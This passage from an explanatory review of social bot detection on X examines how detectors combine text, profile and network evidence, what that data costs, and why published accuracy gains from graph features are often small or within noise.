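On X, an account can normally follow or mention others without their agreement. Incoming links from humans are therefore better evidence that an account is human than its outgoing links are, and incoming links from bots are weak evidence that it is a bot. This limits a common argument for network features. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, a survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), argues that fake accounts can easily manipulate their posts and profiles but have little control over their position in the network, because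 the other person has to accept a connection. That is true of friend requests, and it is also hard to make real people follow a bot back. But even incoming links from humans have limits as evidence. *BotCF*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, notes that methods based only on links become much less effective once bots have established enough links with normal users.

### What network data costs

Network features need more data than text features, and since 2023 that data has been expensive. According to Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, developers used to choose between flat rates of $200 and $5,000. X now charges $0.005 for each post, $0.01 for each user profile and $0.01 for each entry in a list of followers or followed accounts. At those rates, checking one account with 500 followers that follows 500 others would cost:

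| Data | Records | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The account's own posts | 200 | $1.00 |
| Posts mentioning the account | 100 | $0.50 |
| Profiles of 100 contacts | 100 | $1.00 |
| Lists of followers and followed accounts | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| 200 posts from each account on those lists | 200,000 | $1,000.00 |

A detector that uses only text needs the data in the first row. A detector like BotRGCN also needs the data in the last two rows, although it can work with a sample of neighbours, and accounts in the same study often share some neighbours. Collecting the 3.7 million follow links in TwiBot-22 would cost about $37,000 today, not including any posts.

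Other platforms have also restricted access to their data. Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying public posts, the year after Twitter ended free access (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Researchers who study risks in the European Union can also get data through Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give them access. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls this helpful but not a perfect solution. These platforms include X and, since August 2026, Reddit, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

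X has been slow to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission fined the company in December 2025 for breaching the act, and in July 2026 accepted its plan to comply. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised eligible researchers free access to public data, faster decisions on applications and an end to contract terms that forbid them to scrape public data. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient overall. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

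Researchers mostly test new detectors on stored networks. Zhang and colleagues tested their 2026 method on three collections published between 2015 and 2023. These networks are often incomplete. TwiBot-20, for example, has slightly fewer links than accounts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan warn that labelled accounts in such collections are often far apart, which leaves a graph neural network with little to learn from their connections.

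## How do detectors combine and weight the two?

An account's posts may look human while its contacts look like bots. To give such an account a single score, a detector has to combine the two kinds of evidence, a step known as fusion, and weight each one. Only a few designs have one number for the weight of text. In the others, the weight either is spread over thousands of yes-or-no questions or varies from account to account.

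### One forest for all features

Botometer's first versions fed all 1,150 features into one random forest without marking which came from text and which from the network. Any weighting is implicit in the trees. A feature matters more if many trees use it to split accounts and those splits separate bots from humans well.

The weight of word entropy also depends on an account's other features. A decision tree might first test whether most of an account's contacts have default profiles, and test word entropy only if they do. For all other accounts, word entropy has no weight in that tree.

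Researchers usually summarise these weights with Gini importance, which is based on how much each question reduces impurity. Suppose a question divides 100 accounts, half of them bots, into a group of 60 with 45 bots and a group of 40 with 5 bots. The impurity is 0.5 before the question. Afterwards it is 0.375 in the first group and 0.219 in the second, which averages 0.3125 when weighted by size, so the question reduces impurity by 0.1875. A feature's importance is the total reduction from its questions, averaged over all trees, with more weight for questions that more of the training accounts reach.

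Varol and colleagues ranked Botometer's features this way 100 times, using random sets of 10,000 accounts. Text features, network features and the traits of an account's contacts were all important. The ten highest-ranked features were enough for an AUC of 0.9.

It is tempting to add up the importance of all the text features and compare the total with that of the network features. But the totals can mislead, for several reasons:

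- **Correlated features share credit.** If the mean and median of word entropy carry nearly the same information, some trees will use one and some the other, so each gets about half the credit. Both can then rank low even if the detector would do much worse without the pair. The redundancy that Varol and colleagues found was greatest among content and sentiment features, so single text features are especially likely to look less useful than they are.
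- **Large groups get more chances.** At each question, a forest typically considers a random selection of features, often as many as the square root of the total, which here is about 34. Botometer had 160 content features but only 24 timing features. With 34 candidates, at least one content feature would be available for over 99% of questions, while about 48% of questions would have no timing feature to choose from.
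- **Some features offer more places to split.** A follower count can be cut at thousands of values and a yes-or-no feature at only one, so the count is more likely to separate the training accounts well by luck.
- **Common types of bot dominate.** Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues point out that the number of training accounts that share a cue affects whether the trees choose it. When they added up to 800 newer accounts to the more than 67,000 behind version 3, the forest was slow to learn from them because the older bots still determined most of its questions.

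Gini importance is also specific to tree-based models. *Exploring social bots* uses it to select features before comparing several classifiers, and warns that this gives the random forest an advantage.

### One forest for each type of bot

Botometer's version 4 has one forest for humans and six for different types of bot: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, political "astroturf" bots, financial bots and others. The developers train each bot forest on one type of bot and an equal number of humans, so common types can't dominate the training at the expense of rare ones. They can also add a forest for a new type without retraining the rest.

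If *s*₀ is the bot score from the human forest and *s*₁ to *s*₆ are the scores from the bot forests, the detector finds the largest of

1 − *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₆

and uses the bot score of the forest it came from. The published design then calibrates this score, but Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues left that step out of the service they deployed.

The weight of text therefore depends on which forest determines the final score. The best cue was a text feature for traditional spambots but not for fake followers, so an account's wording could matter a great deal if the spam forest determines the score but very little if the fake-follower forest does.

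The rule can also make the score jump. Suppose the human forest gives an account 0.3, so that 1 − *s*₀ is 0.7. If the strongest bot forest gives 0.69, the rule uses the human forest's score of 0.3. If the bot forest gives 0.71, the score is 0.71, so a tiny change in one cue can more than double the score. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues note that the rule moves likely bots towards 1 and likely humans towards 0. This helps to separate them, but it also makes borderline accounts look clearer than they are.

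Taking the maximum also gives a human more chances to be mistaken for a bot. If each of the six bot forests wrongly outscored the human forest for 2% of humans, and these errors were independent, about 11% of humans would get a bot's score. The errors probably overlap because the forests use the same features, so the actual increase would be smaller.

### Text inside a graph neural network

In a graph neural network, text and network evidence usually mix before there is a separate score for either. BotRGCN places an account's text embeddings and profile data side by side in one list, *r*. Feng and colleagues then compute the account's starting values as

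*x* = φ(*Wr* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* hold learned weights and φ is a simple function applied to each number. Every number in *x* can draw on both the text and the profile. Message passing then adds the neighbours' values, which also contain text.

A toy detector shows why nobody can fully separate the contributions of language and network cues once they are combined. It scores an account as 0.5*t* + 0.3*n*, where *t* measures how bot-like the account's own posts are and *n* is the average of *t* over its neighbours. The second term depends on both the network, which determines whose posts count, and the content of those posts. Removing all text would therefore eliminate both terms, and removing all links would eliminate the second. An experimenter who measured the effect of each removal separately would count the neighbours' posts in both.

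Designers can still choose how to combine the account's own data before message passing starts. For their detector BotCF, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of combining text, profile data and community features, which describe the larger groups an account belongs to. Each kind of data is represented as a vector, or list of numbers, and the two simplest methods add the vectors number by number or join them end to end. The other two use attention, which compares one set of vectors (the queries) with another (the keys) to calculate weights, then uses those weights to average a third set (the values). All three sets come from the same combined data in self-attention and from different kinds of data in cross-attention.

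| Method in BotCF | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| Placing end to end | 86.3% | 81.1% |
| Self-attention | 86.0% | 80.3% |
| Cross-attention | 86.5% | 81.3% |

Cross-attention did best, but it beat placing the lists end to end by less than 0.3 percentage points on each collection. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so this is weak evidence that the more complicated method is better.

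The role of text is also unclear in the cross-attention version. In the variant without community features, the queries and keys come from the text and the values from the profile, so the text determines the weights used to average the profile data but is not itself averaged. Liu and colleagues describe the full version as taking the queries and keys from the community features and the values from the profile, which leaves out the text. This is probably a mistake in the description, since they present the method as combining all three.

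### Weights that differ between accounts

Attention can also give each neighbour its own weight. *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021) does this separately for the accounts a user follows and for the user's followers. A second attention step then weights the two results.

The detector calculates a compatibility score *z* for each neighbour from the two accounts' lists. Each neighbour's weight is its *e*^*z* divided by the sum of *e*^*z* over all neighbours, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The lists include text embeddings, so a neighbour can get a large attention weight because of how it writes, and the weight doesn't measure network evidence alone.

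A mixture of experts is another way to vary the weights. It consists of several models, the experts, and a further model called a gate, which calculates how much weight each expert gets for a particular account. With one expert for text and one for the network, the score could be

*s* = *g*(*x*) *s*_text + (1 − *g*(*x*)) *s*_network,

where *g*(*x*) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the account's data, *x*.

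Suppose the text expert scores two accounts at 0.2 and the network expert scores both at 0.8. The first account belongs to a community in which many people follow automated weather alerts, so bot contacts are weak evidence, and the gate gives text a weight of 0.7. The account's combined score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The second belongs to a group of football fans who all post much the same match updates, so wording is weak evidence, and the gate gives text a weight of only 0.3. Its combined score is 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would call only the second account a bot, although each expert scored the two accounts the same.

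*BotMoE* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses a mixture of this general kind to adapt a detector to different Twitter communities, with separate experts for different kinds of data. This makes sense because normal behaviour differs so much between communities. But the gate has to learn from labelled accounts, and it may learn the wrong weights for a community with few of them. Qian and colleagues had a similar concern. They saw a gate that varied by account as one more source of instability, so they replaced it with a fixed number in the graph part of their detector.

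### Separate models, combined at the end

Their detector, CSC, published in 2026, uses late fusion, which means that separate models score the account before anything combines their results. It works as follows:

1. Four experts each give the account a score: a graph model (G), a profile model (P), a text model (T) and a model of structured data (D), such as statistics on activity and interactions.
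2. The detector calibrates each score, because 0.9 from one expert may mean something different from 0.9 from another.
3. It takes a weighted average of the four calibrated scores.
4. It calls the account a bot if the average reaches a threshold.

For the second step, CSC uses Platt scaling. A raw score *p* becomes

*q* = σ(*a* logit(*p*) + *b*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) and σ is the reverse operation, which turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Qian and colleagues fit *a* and *b* for each expert on validation data, which consists of labelled accounts that they keep out of the training data. If a text model is overconfident, *a* might be 0.5. With *b* at 0, a raw score of 0.9 would then become 0.75.

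The fused score is

*s* = *w*_G *q*_G + *w*_P *q*_P + *w*_T *q*_T + *w*_D *q*_D,

where no weight is negative and the four add up to 1. With weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, an account with scores of 0.8 for its graph, 0.6 for its profile, 0.1 for its text and 0.7 for its structured data would get 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.53.

Qian and colleagues try many combinations of weights and thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1 on the validation data. On TwiBot-22, this gave a threshold of about 0.2, so the account above would count as a bot by a wide margin. A researcher who wanted very few false positives would need a higher threshold and perhaps different weights, because the best weights for F1 may not be the best for that purpose.

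CSC appears to be the only design that gives text its own explicit weight, *w*_T, but the tables in the paper do not report the chosen weights. Even a reported *w*_T would be hard to interpret, because the graph model takes text embeddings as well as structured data as inputs, so text can also affect the score through *w*_G. The exact weights also hardly matter for F1, since equal weights gave 0.592 on TwiBot-22 and the chosen ones gave 0.595. When very different weights work almost equally well, the best-scoring ones are a poor measure of how useful each kind of evidence is.

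A weighted average also hides disagreement between the experts. With equal weights, an account that gets 0.5 from all four experts has the same fused score as one that gets 0.1 for its text, 0.9 for its graph and 0.5 from the other two. CSC therefore adds a fifth model, the inconsistency expert. Its inputs are the four calibrated scores, their variance and range, and the gaps between the graph score and each of the others. It also takes measures of how well the profile fits the account's behaviour, such as whether the account follows far more people than follow it.

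CSC calibrates the fifth model's score and includes it in the average with its own weight. Qian and colleagues do not assume that disagreement points to a bot, since missing data or a person's unusual circle of friends could also cause it. The model therefore has to learn from labelled accounts which kinds of disagreement matter.

So far, this has made little difference. Qian and colleagues sorted 100,000 test accounts from TwiBot-22 into three equal groups by how much the experts disagreed. In the group with the most disagreement, the fifth model corrected 96 decisions and introduced 38 errors. In the other two groups together, it corrected 6 and introduced 12. Overall, the detector classified 52 more of the 100,000 accounts correctly. Either disagreement contains little extra information on this collection, or a simple model of it misses most of the information it contains.

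### Counting the same evidence twice

A weighted average can never be higher than its highest input. If the text and network cues each give an 80% chance that an account is a bot, their average is also 80%, even though two independent pieces of evidence should be more convincing than one. The alternative is to multiply the cues' likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more common each cue is among bots than among humans.

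Suppose a population has 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, so the odds are even before any evidence. A text cue appears in 400 of the bots and 100 of the humans, a likelihood ratio of 4. A network cue appears in 300 bots and 50 humans, a ratio of 6. The chance that an account with both cues is a bot depends on how much they overlap:

| Accounts with both cues | Bots | Humans | Share that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
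| The cues are independent among bots and among humans | 120 | 5 | 96% |
| Every account with the network cue also has the text cue | 300 | 50 | 86% |

In the first case, 30% of the 400 bots with the text cue also have the network cue, as do 5% of the 100 humans with the text cue. Multiplying the ratios correctly gives odds of 4 × 6 = 24 to 1 that an account with both cues is a bot, which is a probability of 96%.

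In the second case, the network cue already contains the text cue, which could happen if the network measurement draws on the account's posts. Among accounts with the text cue, the network cue appears in 75% of bots and 50% of humans, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The correct odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or an 86% probability that the account is a bot. Multiplying 4 by 6 would count the text twice and still give 96%, implying that 4% of such accounts are human when the true figure is 14%.

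Real cues usually overlap in part. In CSC, the text and graph scores overlap because both models take text as input. In Botometer, the languages of an account's contacts are network features, but they are related to the language of its own posts. Averaging avoids exaggerating the combined probability, since the average of 80% and 86% is 83%, but it is too cautious when the cues are independent.

Another solution is to let a classifier learn from labelled accounts how much the cues overlap. Ran and colleagues multiply likelihood ratios within each of their 114 link patterns, then pass the logarithms of the resulting scores to a set of decision trees. The trees can learn that two patterns tend to provide overlapping evidence, but they cannot undo the multiplication within a pattern, which treats every pair of neighbours as separate evidence.

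Overlap between the cues also changes what a learned weight means. A classifier might multiply the logarithm of each ratio by a weight and add the results. If the cues are independent, both weights should be 1. If the network cue contains the text cue, the weight should be 0 for text and 1 for the network, even though the text cue is as common among bots and among humans as before. A low weight on text may therefore only mean that the network cue already includes its information.

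### Reading sub-scores

Some detectors report sub-scores as well as an overall score. Botometer's version 3 had six, for profile, contacts, content, sentiment, network and timing. Yang and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper on that version that the sub-scores are meant to help users see which features contribute to the overall score. But each sub-score came from a separate model using only one class of features, so it shows how bot-like the account looks on that evidence alone.

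The sub-scores help a user decide what to check. If the content sub-score is high and the others are low, the user can read the posts and may find that they come from a person who shares a lot of headlines. A user cannot tell from the sub-scores how much the content contributed to the overall score, because the overall model is a separate forest with its own splits. Sub-scores based on one kind of evidence also miss suspicious combinations. For example, an account may post in Portuguese while most of its contacts post in Japanese. Neither fact is suspicious alone, but a forest with all the features could learn that the combination is.

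Users also cannot multiply sub-scores as if they were independent. Posting in several languages, for example, could raise an account's sub-scores for both content and contacts even if it is not a bot.

Version 4 also had six sub-scores, but each was for a type of bot. A high "spammer" score means the account resembles known spammers, which could be because of its wording, its followers or both. Yang and colleagues note in their 2024 handbook chapter that BotometerLite has no such scores. Botometer X's archived scores come from BotometerLite, so its users cannot get this breakdown for old accounts.

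A fixed weight for text against network is therefore unlikely to suit every detector. The best weights depend on what else the detector measures, which bots it is looking for and which errors its users most want to avoid. Studies even differ on which broad kinds of evidence work best. Varol and colleagues got their best results from a single class of evidence when they used profile data. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a review, describes a study of spam accounts in which profile data was the least effective kind of evidence, while interactions and communities were the most effective.

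Weights that work well can also become outdated. On TwiBot-22, CSC's text model had the highest F1 and AUC of the four experts, but it missed many more bots when Qian and colleagues replaced the bots' posts with human ones. A detector that had learned to rely heavily on text would have to learn new weights if bots started to write like humans.

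## How much does each kind of cue add to accuracy?

A feature's weight is a poor measure of its usefulness, so researchers also train detectors on different kinds of evidence and compare the results. These experiments can measure how well a cue works alone, how much accuracy one particular detector loses without it, or how much accuracy the cue adds to the best detector that uses only the other evidence.

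Suppose that, at the same false positive rate, a text model finds 60 of 100 bots, a profile model finds 80, and a detector that combines them finds 85. Text finds 60 bots alone but adds only five to the profile model's total. If a better profile model could find 84 without using any posts, the combined detector would find only one more than the best alternative. A researcher deciding whether to pay for the posts needs to know this gain over the best alternative. It is the hardest of these figures to measure because somebody may always build a better alternative.

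### The collections behind the results

Most of the recent comparisons use TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. In TwiBot-20, crowd workers labelled only 11,826 of the roughly 230,000 accounts, and 56% of those labelled are bots. The dataset has 33 million posts but only about one follow link per account, so most of an account's real contacts are missing.

TwiBot-22 contains a million accounts, 88 million posts, and relations such as follows, retweets, mentions and likes. Feng and colleagues collected the accounts by starting from that of the machine learning conference NeurIPS and working outwards through follow links, favouring accounts that differed in traits such as follower count. Experts labelled 1,000 accounts, and the team labelled the rest by combining the outputs of hand-written rules and seven trained models. Three of those models were graph neural networks, including one of the same type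 as BotRGCN. This may give BotRGCN an advantage on TwiBot-22, because a similar model's predictions influenced some of the labels.

MGTAB is another Twitter benchmark, with several types of relation between accounts. Qian and colleagues followed its test procedure for their TwiBot-20 results and also tested CSC on a third collection, MGStBot-large.

How good a score is depends on the share of bots in the test set. On TwiBot-20, calling every account a bot would give an F1 of 0.72. On TwiBot-22, 14% of all accounts are bots, but the accuracy, precision and F1 that Liu and colleagues list for BotRGCN imply a share of about 29% in the test set. Calling every account in that test set a bot would give an F1 of about 0.45, and calling every account human would give an accuracy of about 71%. The text-only RoBERTa detector, which got 72% of TwiBot-22 accounts right, was therefore barely more accurate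 than calling every account human.

### Single cues

In 2017, Varol and colleagues trained a separate model on each of Botometer's six classes of features. The profile and content models each had an AUC above 0.9, and the other four each had one above 0.8. A model using all six classes reached 0.95 on the honeypot data, so adding the other five classes to profile features raised the AUC by less than 0.05. They limited their conclusion about the value of profile and content features to simple bots.

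The newer collections are harder. Qian and colleagues compared several detectors in 2026, with these results (F1 first, then AUC):

| Model and evidence | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | MGStBot-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa: text | 0.765 / 0.789 | 0.548 / 0.747 | 0.719 / 0.899 |
| LightGBM: tabular account data | 0.850 / 0.830 | 0.567 / 0.778 | 0.850 / 0.968 |
| BotRGCN: text, profile and links | 0.879 / 0.929 | 0.577 / 0.776 | 0.736 / 0.918 |
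| CSC: all of these kinds | 0.883 / 0.933 | 0.596 / 0.781 | 0.853 / 0.962 |

LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It needs no graph.

The text-only model was the weakest of the four on every collection, but the order of the tabular and graph models varied. By AUC, the graph model, BotRGCN, was well ahead of the tabular model, LightGBM, on TwiBot-20, level with it on TwiBot-22, and well behind it on MGStBot-large, where LightGBM also beat CSC. A researcher who tested on only one of these collections could have concluded that the graph was essential, irrelevant or harmful, depending on which one they used.

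Links alone did much worse. Liu and colleagues tested three models that use only the pattern of links. On TwiBot-20, these models classified 56% to 63% of accounts correctly, while calling every account a bot would get 56%. On a collection from 2015, they got 94% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that bots have since become harder to tell from real users, but the collections also differ in other ways. Researchers bought the 2015 bots from three websites, and accounts from the same seller may well follow the same customers, which would make them easy to detect from links. TwiBot-20 has one link per account, which gives such models very little information.

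### Removing one cue at a time

An ablation removes part of a detector and measures the change. *LMBot* (2023), which describes a detector with a language model and a graph neural network, reports one of the few ablations that cover posts, profile and graph in the same design. On TwiBot-20, the results were:

| Removed from LMBot | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.63% | |
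| Profile data | 71.34% | 14.29 |
| Posts | 82.80% | 2.83 |
| Graph neural network | 84.05% | 1.58 |

Profile data mattered far more than posts or links. LMBot's language model reads the profile data as text, so removing the model is a poor test of what posts contribute. Training only the graph neural network lowered accuracy by almost 12 points, to 73.97%, which is about four times the loss from removing the posts.

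In the TwiBot-22 benchmark paper, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested the graph more thoroughly by removing the graph component from six detectors and evaluating them on both TwiBot collections. F1 fell in all 12 comparisons and accuracy in 10, but the size of the loss varied widely. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN's F1 fell from 57.5% to 41.2%, while that of RGT, the attention-based graph model described earlier, fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%. Both detectors had the same results without their graph components, so the difference comes entirely from how well each used the graph. If only RGT had been tested, the network would have appeared to add almost nothing.

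Part of BotRGCN's large drop in F1 may come from the threshold. An F1 of 41.2% is lower than the 45% a detector would get by calling every account a bot. Together with an accuracy of 75.4%, it implies that the stripped-down model found about 30% of the bots, and that about 70% of the accounts it flagged were bots. A lower threshold would have found more bots and might have raised F1 considerably. Qian and colleagues found that, with the same scores on TwiBot-22, CSC's F1 was 0.594 at a threshold of 0.19 but 0.436 at 0.5. That difference is about as large as the drop in F1 from removing BotRGCN's graph. AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so it is a safer measure of how much information a cue provides.

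### How profile data confuses the comparison

Most detectors that use a graph also use profile data, which text-only detectors usually don't. If a graph detector does better than a text-only one, the profile data may be the reason. Profile and network cues also overlap, because a profile's follower count is a summary of the network.

Feng and colleagues compared 35 detectors in 2022. The best accuracy with each combination of evidence was:

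| Evidence | Detectors tested | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5 | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| Other features only, mostly from the profile | 6 | 81.6% | 76.5% |
| Text and other features | 8 | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| Text, other features and graph | 14 | 86.9% | 79.7% |

The two remaining detectors used a graph and other features without text, and neither reached 75%.

Feng and colleagues concluded that graph-based methods are generally more effective, because the top five detectors on each collection all used a graph. But those detectors also used text and other features. On TwiBot-20, the best graph detector was 11.4 points more accurate than the best detector using text alone, but only 2.9 points more accurate than the best one using text and other features. Even the 2.9 points may overstate what the graph adds, because the best of 14 graph detectors is likely to beat the best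 of eight others by luck alone. The most accurate detector on TwiBot-20 was only 74.9% accurate on TwiBot-22, where the best detector using neither text nor a graph did better.

The choice of comparison model can exaggerate a gain even more. Liu and colleagues report that BotCF was 22 percentage points more accurate on TwiBot-20 than a model they describe as using only profile data. That model also used posts, and it scored 64.5%. The best of the benchmark's detectors that rely mostly on profile data scored 81.6%, about five points below BotCF.

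An experiment by Qian and colleagues more cleanly separates the effect of profile and activity data from that of links. They first gave a graph neural network only text and links, then added CSC's structured account data. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.875 on TwiBot-20 and from 0.536 to 0.578 on TwiBot-22. Both versions used the same links, so the improvement came from the added account data.

Using links to read neighbours' posts seems to have helped the text-only version little. Its F1 on TwiBot-20 was 0.767, almost the same as the 0.765 that RoBERTa achieved without any links, and on TwiBot-22 it did slightly worse than RoBERTa. The comparison is rough because the two models process text differently.

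Text can also look useless when a detector has profile data. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on two collections of bots that use large language models. The detector uses profiles, sequences of actions such as posting and replying, and scores from programs that estimate whether a post is machine-written.

| Data used by TRACE-Bot | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
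|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| All except posts | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| All except profiles | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Profiles only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Using the profile alone, the detector did as well as the full version on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24. On Fox8-23, removing the posts changed the number of correct decisions by two, out of 456 test accounts.

Posts may still contain useful evidence. Fox8-23 combines bots from 2023 with humans from several older collections, so it may be possible to tell from a profile which collection an account came from. BotSim-24 comes from a simulation, so its bots' profiles could also differ from real ones for artificial reasons. TRACE-Bot also reduces posts to a few scores and uses its language model only on profile text, so a detector that used the text of the posts might gain more from them.

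Hirwa, Dahunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration*, used 30,000 accounts, half of them bots, from a single collection, TwiBot-22. Profile data alone gave an AUC of 0.756. Adding text embeddings gave 0.751, and adding both text and profile pictures gave 0.756. Neither addition produced a statistically significant change in the classifications. The text model had no extra training on bot data, which may partly explain why adding text didn't help. The profile data also included posting frequency, which already gives some information about automation.

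### What the graph adds to a strong alternative

The best evidence on this point comes from the last stage of CSC, where Qian and colleagues compared their best graph model, their best model without a graph and the full combination:

| Detector | TwiBot-20 F1 | TwiBot-20 AUC | TwiBot-22 F1 | TwiBot-22 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best graph model | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.764 |
| Best model without a graph | 0.882 | 0.933 | 0.590 | 0.776 |
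| Full combination | 0.883 | 0.933 | 0.594 | 0.780 |

On TwiBot-22, the full combination improved F1 by 0.004 over the best model without a graph. On TwiBot-20, the graph model alone had the highest F1, so adding everything else slightly lowered it. These effects are much smaller than the 16-point loss in the BotRGCN ablation, mainly because the graph was compared with a stronger alternative. CSC's best model without a graph had an F1 of 0.590, while BotRGCN without its graph had 0.412. The gain on TwiBot-22 also includes the benefit of calibrating and combining several models, so the links may account for only part of it.

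The same results suggest that the graph adds less on TwiBot-20 than the gap between LightGBM (AUC 0.830) and BotRGCN (0.929) indicated. A stronger model that also uses no graph reached 0.933, slightly above BotRGCN.

Liu and colleagues found a more consistent gain from the network when they added BotCF's community features to five graph models that already used text, profile data and links. Accuracy rose for all five, by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points on TwiBot-20 and by 0.8 to 1.4 points on TwiBot-22. This suggests that, even with the links, the models had not used some of the information in the wider network, but it does not show how much the network as a whole contributes.

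Hirwa and colleagues got the opposite result. Their graph model had an AUC of 0.739, lower than that of profile data alone, but their sampling had removed most of the graph. A link remains only if the accounts at both ends are kept. If they chose accounts at random within each class, keeping about one in nine bots and one in 57 humans, only about one in 3,300 links between humans would remain, compared with one in 87 between bots. The few remaining links gave the model a distorted view of whom humans follow. Hirwa and colleagues blame the missing links for the result and don't treat it as evidence against graphs.

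A graph model can also improve because it is given better descriptions of the accounts. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) present MGDIL, a detector that has a language model summarise each account's posts and turns the summary and profile into an embedding. When they gave these embeddings to five graph models in place of the original account data, all five reached between 79.1% and 79.6% accuracy on TwiBot-20. One simple graph model rose from 56.1% to 79.1% with the same links. MGDIL itself got 79.8% without a graph, so adding links to its embeddings did not improve accuracy.

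The models in that test had been trained on other collections, which makes the test harder than the usual split of one collection into training and test accounts. The results for posts also differed from TRACE-Bot's. Adding the summaries to the profile data raised MGDIL's accuracy on TwiBot-20 only from 79.80% to 79.83%, but on Fox-2023, which appears to contain the same bots as Fox8-23, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 96.4%. Posts had added almost nothing to TRACE-Bot's accuracy on those bots. This may be because TRACE-Bot could learn quirks of the collection's profiles during training, while MGDIL had to rely on cues that also worked on other collections.

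A graph-based detector can work without network cues. *RoGBot* (2025) describes a graph neural network that connects accounts using their text and profile data, without any follow links. If such a detector beats a text-only one, the result does not show whether data on who communicates with whom improves accuracy.

### Differences that may be noise

Training a neural network starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so the same design can give different results with different seeds. Researchers repeat the training with several seeds and report the standard deviation, which measures how much the results typically vary. If the gap in accuracy between two models is much smaller than this, it is hard to distinguish from luck.

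| Comparison | Gap (percentage points) | Larger standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CSC over BotRGCN, F1 on TwiBot-22 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| CSC over LightGBM, AUC on TwiBot-22 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| LightGBM over CSC, AUC on MGStBot-large | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| CSC over LightGBM, F1 on MGStBot-large | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Post summaries in MGDIL, accuracy on TwiBot-20 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Post summaries in MGDIL, accuracy on Fox-2023 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

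CSC's lead over BotRGCN on TwiBot-22 is far larger than the variation between runs, and LightGBM's higher AUC on MGStBot-large also looks real. CSC's higher F1 on MGStBot-large could easily be due to chance, as could its AUC lead over LightGBM on TwiBot-22, where LightGBM's results varied a lot. The gain from post summaries on Fox-2023 is about twice the larger standard deviation, so it is probably real.

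CSC's final gain in F1 on TwiBot-22, from 0.590 to 0.594, is also less than twice the full detector's standard deviation of 0.0023. Qian and colleagues report the full detector's F1 as 0.594 in one comparison and 0.596 in another, a difference nearly half as large as the gain.

Repeating the training doesn't account for chance in which accounts are chosen for testing. A test set with a tenth of TwiBot-20's labelled accounts has about 1,180 accounts, so an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Comparing two detectors on the same accounts is more precise, because the difficulty of the accounts affects both. Hirwa and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which uses only the accounts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Liu and colleagues report averages of three runs, without standard deviations or such a test. In BotCF, community features raised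 accuracy on TwiBot-20 by 0.86 percentage points, or about ten test accounts.

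## Do the accuracy figures hold for new accounts?

Most researchers measure accuracy by splitting a single collection of accounts. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection into five parts, train the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The test accounts are new to the detector, but the same team found and labelled them in the same way as the training accounts.

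Suppose a team buys 1,000 fake followers from a seller who created them all last March, and adds 1,000 people who joined over the past ten years. A rule that labels every account created last March a bot will do very well in all five tests, but it will miss another seller's bots and flag real people who joined that month.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* notes that a detector's performance is unknown for types of bot and periods that its tests did not cover. Researchers have since measured accuracy in such cases and found that it often falls sharply.

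### Testing on another collection

Varol and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95 for their 2017 model in cross-validation on the honeypot accounts, but it reached only 0.85 on their newer, hand-labelled accounts. Some of this drop comes from the many borderline cases in the newer sample. The model correctly classified more than 90% of accounts with scores below 0.4, but only about 60% to 80% of those between 0.4 and 0.8. Its accuracy was 86% when weighted to match the mix of scores among active accounts.

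A model trained only on hand-labelled accounts had an AUC of 0.89, and one trained on both collections had 0.94. The test of the second model again included the easier honeypot bots, so the 0.94 isn't good evidence of an almost complete recovery. Both figures also come from cross-validation, so they don't measure how the retrained models would do on a third collection.

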